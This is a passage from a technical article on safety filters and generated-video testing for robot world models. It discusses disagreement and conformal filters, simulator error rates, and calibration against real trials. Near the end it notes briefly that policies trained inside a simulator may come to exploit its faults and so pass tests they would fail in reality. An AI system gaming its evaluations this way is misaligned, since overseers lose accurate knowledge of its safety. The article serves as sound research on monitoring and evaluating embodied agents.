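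If disagreement is 0.8 on the first step of a plan and 0.1 on each of the next nine, the average is only 0.17. Using the highest value instead would catch the warning on the first step. But if the rollout then drifts back to familiar states, a danger later in the plan would produce no warning. Seo and colleagues' filter avoids some of this problem by checking one step at a time when the robot acts, though its value function learned from imagined runs of up to 30 steps. Berger and colleagues call their evidence for the drift qualitative, and they tested only Dreamer-style models. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem.

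Cao and Bansal therefore use the prediction error. Their filter draws a ball around the predicted state $\hat z_{t+1}$, with a radius $q$ based on recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value inside it:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q}V(z)$$

Suppose the value at the predicted state is 0.4 and falls by 0.5 for each unit of distance towards danger. When recent errors are small and $q=0.2$, the worst value within distance $q$ of the predicted state is 0.3, and the robot may proceed. When recent errors are large and $q=1$, the worst value is −0.1, and the fallback takes over. In the slippery zone, the errors rose immediately and the filter steered the car away in time.

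In the hardware test, an arm had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws under each of three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs in all. In ordinary conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, Cao and Bansal's filter and the disagreement filter still rescued many, while the other two rescued few. When the model received camera images ten steps late, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as Cao and Bansal's. Disagreement stayed low in this condition, possibly because late images still look familiar.

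In one of their simulations, an arm had to move a globe past a vase. After the researchers disturbed the model's timing, the disagreement filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the arm, and the error-based filter completed more runs. The error-based filter has a more basic limitation, however: it can respond only to mistakes that have already happened. That works for a slippery floor that the robot crosses in many steps, but it won't help if the first wrong prediction is that a glass shelf will hold a heavy pot.

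### Guarantees about averages

Cao and Bansal adjust the radius by adaptive conformal inference. The user chooses a target share $\alpha$ of steps on which the error may exceed the radius, and after each step the method updates a working value:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and a lower $\alpha_t$ gives a larger radius. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

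This holds for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not, but only on average over time. With these settings, the share of misses after $T$ steps is within $17/T$ of the target. After 100 steps, or about 7 seconds on the real arm, it could still be as high as 37%. That upper limit takes 1,700 steps, or nearly two minutes, to fall to 21%. The average can also be on target even if the misses fall on the few steps when the robot is near a child.

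An unlimited radius would often stop the robot, so Cao and Bansal cap it. They set the cap using calibration runs, which do have to be exchangeable with the new run. For the settings in the tomato test, their theorem guarantees with at least 75% probability that the share of steps that are misses is at most 45% plus an allowance that shrinks over time. They note that the filter's recovery actions may break the exchangeability assumption if the calibration runs contain none. The filter did much better in the experiments than this bound suggests, so the experiments are the better reason to use it.

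In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply the same update to the filter's threshold. After each action, the method compares the action's estimated safety with a new estimate that uses the next observation. If the first estimate was too optimistic, the threshold tends to rise. They tested this only in simulation. In a driving task with obstacles, an unfiltered car spent 287 of every 1,000 steps in states that the value function rated unsafe and reached 5.9 goals per run. A car with a fixed threshold spent 140 steps in those states and reached 1.2 goals, and one with the strictest adaptive threshold spent 20 and reached 0.8.

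The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, applies to the learned safety value, not to actual collisions. If the value function was trained on an inaccurate world model, both estimates can be wrong at the same time. Cao and Bansal saw this in the slippery zone, where the gap between the two estimates stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up.

### Models that predict a single future

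Most JEPA world models output one latent state with no probabilities, so they can't represent chance. Suppose a cat on the stairs is equally likely to move left, to −1, or right, to +1. A predictor trained on squared error minimizes its average error by predicting 0, the middle, where the cat never goes. A planner that uses this prediction treats both sides as clear, although the cat has a 50% chance of being on each.

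Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, proposes a variational version that predicts a distribution over latent states. In the simplest case this is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions, and the prediction part of the loss is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\lVert z'-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+d\log\sigma$$

If $\sigma$ is fixed, minimising this is the same as minimising the squared error, so an ordinary JEPA is a special case. If the model predicts $\sigma$ instead, it learns a large value for the cat, and a planner that draws samples will get some with the cat on the left and others with it on the right. So far Huang has tested the idea only on a toy system with a noisy distraction. The predicted spread also reflects only the randomness the model has learned, and a single network can predict a narrow spread for something it has never seen.

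Disagreement between several ordinary predictors could still serve as a signal. Seo and colleagues tried networks that predict only a mean, as a deterministic JEPA does. With these, the block-pulling arm failed in 18% of runs, about as often as with the full method, but it left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8% for the full method. Engineers could therefore add some caution to existing JEPA planners, but the robot would stop too often.

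### Curiosity and familiar harm

Caution conflicts with the curiosity that LeCun wants in his agents. Berger and colleagues note that researchers already use ensemble disagreement to guide exploration as well as to promote caution. If curiosity lowers the cost by $\beta u$ while caution raises it by $\lambda u$, the planner minimises

$$C(p)+(\lambda-\beta)\,u(p)$$

With $\beta=\lambda$, the curiosity bonus and the disagreement penalty cancel, and the planner again chooses an unfamiliar plan if it has the best predicted score. With a larger $\beta$, it seeks out whatever its model predicts least reliably, which might be a baby if the robot works in a home. Engineers can separate curiosity from caution by letting the robot explore only in a simulator or an empty room. They could also keep a hard limit on disagreement and allow curiosity below it, but the robot would then tend to work close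 to the limit.

Exploration also removes the warning. After a robot has taken a hundred unlocked bicycles from a rack, its model predicts the next theft very well. The networks make similar predictions and the prediction error is small, so a filter based on either signal lets the robot proceed.

Seo and colleagues warn that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation. An accurate prediction can also leave out what matters. Suppose a robot clears old papers from the kitchen table every evening, and tonight one of them is the last letter from the owner's mother. The model correctly predicts that the paper will bend and fall into the bin, but the prediction leaves out the letter's importance to the owner.

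Uncertainty about what people want needs its own measure. ReQueST's reward networks could provide one, since they can disagree about whether an outcome is good even when the outcome is easy to predict. But if every labelled clip showed a person approving as old papers went into the bin, the networks would also agree that a handwritten letter belongs there. A robot that has no language and halts when its prediction error is high would then stop for a strangely shaped bin but throw the letter away. With a language model, a user can say to ask before throwing away anything handwritten.

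## Testing embodied agents inside generated video

Before a robot ever handles a real handwritten letter, a good test could reveal that it will throw letters away. If the agent is a language model, a tester can describe a table with a letter on it and ask what should happen to the papers. The answer may not match what the model would actually do, but it takes little effort to get, so the tester can try hundreds of variations. A robot without language can't answer, so its overseers have to put it in the situation and watch. They can do that with a letter but not with a toddler next to a pan of boiling oil, so engineers have started to generate dangerous situations as video.

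### How the test works

The test starts from one picture of a scene. The agent looks at it and chooses its next movements, and a video model generates what the robot's cameras would see if it made them. The agent reacts to the new frames, the video model continues from there, and at the end a judge watches the episode. Write $\pi$ for the agent, $M$ for the video model and $\hat x_t$ for the frames at step $t$:

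$$a_t=\pi(\hat x_t),\qquad \hat x_{t+1}\sim M(\hat x_0,\dots,\hat x_t,a_t),\qquad \text{verdict}=\text{Judge}(\hat x_0,\dots,\hat x_T)$$

The judge may be a person or a model that reads images and text. The world model $M$ belongs to the testers, and the agent doesn't plan with it. The test therefore covers everything the agent does, including the movements of a fast policy that no longer plans and the interventions of a safety filter. Nobody has to interpret a latent state. Most policies in the experiments below take a short written instruction. But the agent and the video model exchange only images and movements, so the same test would work for a planner whose goal is given as a photograph.

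Testing in generated video also saves labour. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that 2,500 real trials of the robot model OpenVLA took 100 hours of human work.

### Gemini's robots in a Veo simulator

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared how robot policies performed in generated video with how they performed in more than 1,600 real trials. They fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to turn a starting picture and a sequence of arm positions into matching video from four camera views. They then ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the simulator and on real robots. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated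 their success rates on real robots.

The team also used an image editor to change the starting pictures, then physically built the changed scenes. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would reduce performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to handle most. The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, which was more familiar.

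For the safety tests, the team focused on scenes in which the danger depended on what the robot did next. They generated scenes paired with requests and used a language model to keep only those that were both hazardous and ambiguous. In one, someone says "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand is close to the block, and the simulated gripper touches the hand. In another, the robot closes a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

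So the method can find real dangers without putting anyone at risk. But Choromanski and colleagues present these results as examples, and don't count how many simulated dangers were false or how many real ones the simulator failed to show.

### Good rankings, wrong rates

*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared four policies in generated video and on a real robot. Several projects from 2026 report similar comparisons, including *PlayWorld*, *ProWorld*, *Physical Canvas* (which adds a sense of touch) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. Most report the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

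| Study | Real trials | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | over 1,600 in all | 0.86, for one policy across changed scenes |
| Li and colleagues | over 1,000 in all | 0.94, averaged over three tasks |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 per policy | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | three policies on four tasks | 0.95 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 60 per policy and task | 0.89, averaged over four tasks |
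| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 90 for each of six policies | 0.98 |

These numbers are encouraging, though several are based on only a few policies. The highest comes from an easier test, in which the video model replayed actions the policies had already chosen. The policies didn't receive the generated frames as input, so they couldn't react to mistakes in them.

A second measure looks only at the ranking. For each policy $i$, it finds the largest real gap in success between $i$ and any policy $j$ that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and then averages these gaps:

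$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{simulator reverses } i \text{ and } j]$$

If a simulator reverses the ranking of two policies that actually succeed 80% and 70% of the time, the score is 0.1. The score was 0.06 when applied to the kinds of scene change in the Veo tests.

A simulator can score perfectly on both correlation and ranking while predicting the wrong success rates. If three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time and the simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation is 1 and the ranking has no errors. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model reached a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. The project's own model ranked all eight policies correctly and was never more than 7 points off, but it was compared against a conventional simulator, which is easier to imitate than a real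 kitchen.

Generated video can also either underestimate or overestimate a policy's success rate. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) tested OpenVLA, a robot policy that had supplied part of the video model's training data. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 91% of the time in a conventional simulator but only 69% in generated video. With random noise added to its actions, it succeeded 9% of the time, but the video model predicted 50%.

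The researchers point out that their model still ranked the task groups correctly, and the noise levels too. But when the two sets of results are compared, the video model scored the ordinary policy below the noisy one. Averaged over the four task groups, it predicted a 42% success rate for the ordinary policy, which really succeeded about two thirds of the time. The margins of error on the predictions overlap, but the true difference between the policies is very large. A later version of this work, WorldGym, reached a correlation of 0.78 with real robots, according to Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the paper.

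### A thousand scenarios

For safety, the important number is usually a small failure rate. Suppose engineers run a robot through 1,000 simulated scenarios, and in 20 of them the real robot would hurt someone. The simulator shows 60% of these failures and invents a failure in 5% of the other scenarios. The number it flags is

$$0.6\times20+0.05\times980=12+49=61$$

Of the 61 flagged cases, 12 are real failures, and the simulator misses 8 others. Counting every flagged case as a failure would give a failure rate of 6.1%, when the true rate is 2%. The list is still useful for choosing which cases to test with real props, because those tests would find about 12 failures among the 61 flagged cases, compared with about one among 61 cases picked at random.

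The same simulator can also compare two robots. If a second robot would hurt someone in 40 of the scenarios, the simulator flags $24+48=72$ of its cases. The second robot correctly looks worse than the first, but only 18% worse, even though it is twice as dangerous. If it instead fails in unusual ways and the simulator shows only 20% of its failures, it gets $8+48=56$ flags and looks safer than the first.

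### What generated video gets wrong

In many of these studies, the video model makes mistakes when the robot touches objects. Quevedo and colleagues found that the arm usually moved correctly, but an orange could vanish or one object could turn into another. They suspect that the training videos contain too few frames of objects being handled. In the Veo simulator, a new object sometimes appeared while the gripper was touching a different one. *RoboWorld* (2026) also describes contact as a key limitation.

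A simulator that models contact badly can hide danger even when it predicts a low success rate, so a low rate is not a safety margin. For example, a robot that drops every knife it picks up in the simulator never carries one past a child there, but it may do so in a real kitchen, where its grip works.

According to Wang and colleagues, several of these faults arise because the models generate video that is likely given their training data, without solving any equations of physics. As a result, objects appear and disappear without cause, shapes drift as a rollout gets longer, and the same action can have different results at different times. Choromanski and colleagues describe consistent video of a minute or more as a future milestone, so these tests can't yet show slow harms such as a poisoning. Ma and colleagues studied 324,000 generated segments, chained into episodes of 20 to 30 each.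 They found that whether the video kept following the robot's actions over a long episode mattered more than how realistic it looked.

Errors in the generated video could also trigger a robot's precautions. A robot that halts when it sees something unfamiliar, as the Jenga robot with the disagreement filter does, might halt because a generated cup has melted into the table. It would then look more cautious in the simulator than it really is.

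For safety testing, the worst fault may be that the video continues as if an unusual action had worked. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models showed the task being completed after a failed grasp, though further training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues altered successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. A robot world model fine-tuned on ordinary data still predicted success for 80% of 484 action sequences that had failed.

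When Xu and colleagues also trained the model on altered sequences they had executed, including both failures and successes, this figure fell to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run. But in one run, the share of successful sequences that the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. On a real robot arm, the share of failures for which the model predicted an outcome closer to success fell from 90% to 33%.

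A low rate of false optimism can also be misleading. On another group of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it predicted failure for 99% of the successes.

A simulator may correctly predict that a robot will fail but show the wrong kind of failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drops a cloth on the way to a basket, while the generated video shows it trying to pick up the basket. Both count as failures, so the success rates agree, but an engineer who watched the video would try to fix the robot's choice of target when the problem is its grip. Across seven world models, the predicted frequencies of planning mistakes and clumsy execution were off by 16 to 34 points on average in one set of tasks.

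Zhang and colleagues also looked for places where a small change to a scene, such as moving the basket, made a policy much less successful. In 95% of these comparisons, the world models understated the drop in success. This is a problem for safety testers, who need to know, for example, how far a pan can move before the robot starts knocking it off the stove. The reference in these comparisons was a conventional simulator, though the benchmark also includes 400 trials on a real humanoid robot as a reference for the kinds and timing of failures.

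The judge makes mistakes too. *RoboWorld* includes cases in which a language model gave high scores for success although almost nothing in the scene had changed. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 48 real episodes that people had already labelled. These judges check whether the task was completed. A robot that grabs the red block and hits someone's hand has still completed its task, so a safety judge needs different questions and its own check against human labels.

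### Elephants, tornadoes and other rare events

Simulated tests seem especially useful for self-driving cars, because the worst situations are too rare or dangerous to stage. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can put its driving software in front of a tornado, a truck facing the wrong way or an elephant. Engineers can change the weather with a written prompt, rearrange the other road users, or replay a recorded drive with the car behaving differently, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The simulator produces both camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that Waymo's cars rely on.

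Waymo built its world model for self-driving cars on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive 3D environments. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can show things Waymo's cars have never recorded. *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* reports that Genie 3 also retains what an object looks like after it leaves the picture, while earlier models lost that information almost immediately. This should help simulate a child who walks behind a parked van and comes out the other side. Waymo also has a more efficient version for longer scenes.

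Wayve, another self-driving company, has developed a series of driving models called GAIA. Choromanski and colleagues cite GAIA-3 as a similar demonstration that world models and edited scenes can help evaluate safety.

Waymo's post shows many simulated scenes but gives no figures on how well they match real driving. The company could presumably produce those figures for ordinary traffic, since its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously. But it has almost no real data to compare with a simulated encounter with an elephant. Genie 3's training video may include plenty of elephants, but an elephant's lidar readings and its reaction to an approaching car are largely extrapolated. Simulation would be more useful for rarer events, but it is also harder to check against reality.

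The problem extends beyond elephants because a video model learns mostly from ordinary events, while safety tests deliberately look for unusual ones. The results with the noisy policy and the altered demonstrations suggest that the model's errors on unusual events tend to show the robot succeeding when it would really fail. Li and colleagues found that their generated video collapsed into a mosaic when one robot unexpectedly threw both arms straight up, and they propose using such collapses to detect dangerous actions. This could catch some malfunctions. But the collapse probably shows only that the action was unfamiliar to the model, so this method could miss a robot scalding someone with an ordinary movement.

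An agent trained on video is harder to test this way because it may have learned the same mistakes as the simulator. A robot that has wrongly learned that lifting the pan turns off the stove will leave the stove on. If the simulator has learned the same thing, the video will show the stove going out, and the robot will pass the test. Training the simulator on different recordings from the agent's would make this less likely.

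Repeated use can also make errors worse. Engineers who train or select policies inside a simulator will favour those that exploit its errors, much as a planner favours plans that exploit errors in its own world model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a policy can exploit a simulator's visual faults.

### Calibrating the simulator with real trials

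Among the developers of these simulators, Choromanski and colleagues recommend combining many simulated tests with a small number of careful ones on hardware, and Li and colleagues say they don't aim to replace real trials entirely.

Real trials can correct the failure rate in the example above. Suppose they show that the simulator catches a share $h$ of true failures and invents failures in a share $f$ of safe cases. If it flags a share $q$ of all scenarios, the estimated failure rate is

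$$p=\frac{q-f}{h-f}=\frac{0.061-0.05}{0.6-0.05}=0.02$$

which is the true rate. So a simulator can be quite unreliable in single cases and still give a good estimate, as long as its error rates are known.

The correction fails if those error rates were measured in scenes unlike the ones being tested. Suppose the real trials involved cups and toys, where $h$ is 60%, but in scenes with people the simulator catches only 20% of failures. It then flags $4+49=53$ of the 1,000 scenarios, and the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.5%, roughly a quarter of the true one. To measure the right error rates, engineers would need to run real trials of the dangerous scenes, which they built the simulator to avoid.

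Following up only the flagged cases also leaves out the 8 missed failures, which are among the other 939 scenarios. If the engineers picked 100 of those at random and staged them, they would have about a 40% chance of missing all 8. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 real trials with no failures, which is feasible for dropped cups.

Real failures can also improve the simulator itself. *ProWorld* includes failed actions in its training so that the simulator doesn't overrate policies, and Xu and colleagues got the same benefit from the altered demonstrations. But when they left one type of alteration out of the training, the improvement carried over unevenly to that type. A simulator trained on hundreds of examples of one kind of failure, such as dropped cups, may therefore still be wrong about another, such as burned hands.

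For those, engineers have to use props, such as a rubber hand or a doll. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that props can't fully represent the real situation. A doll doesn't pull its hand away or suddenly reach for the pan.
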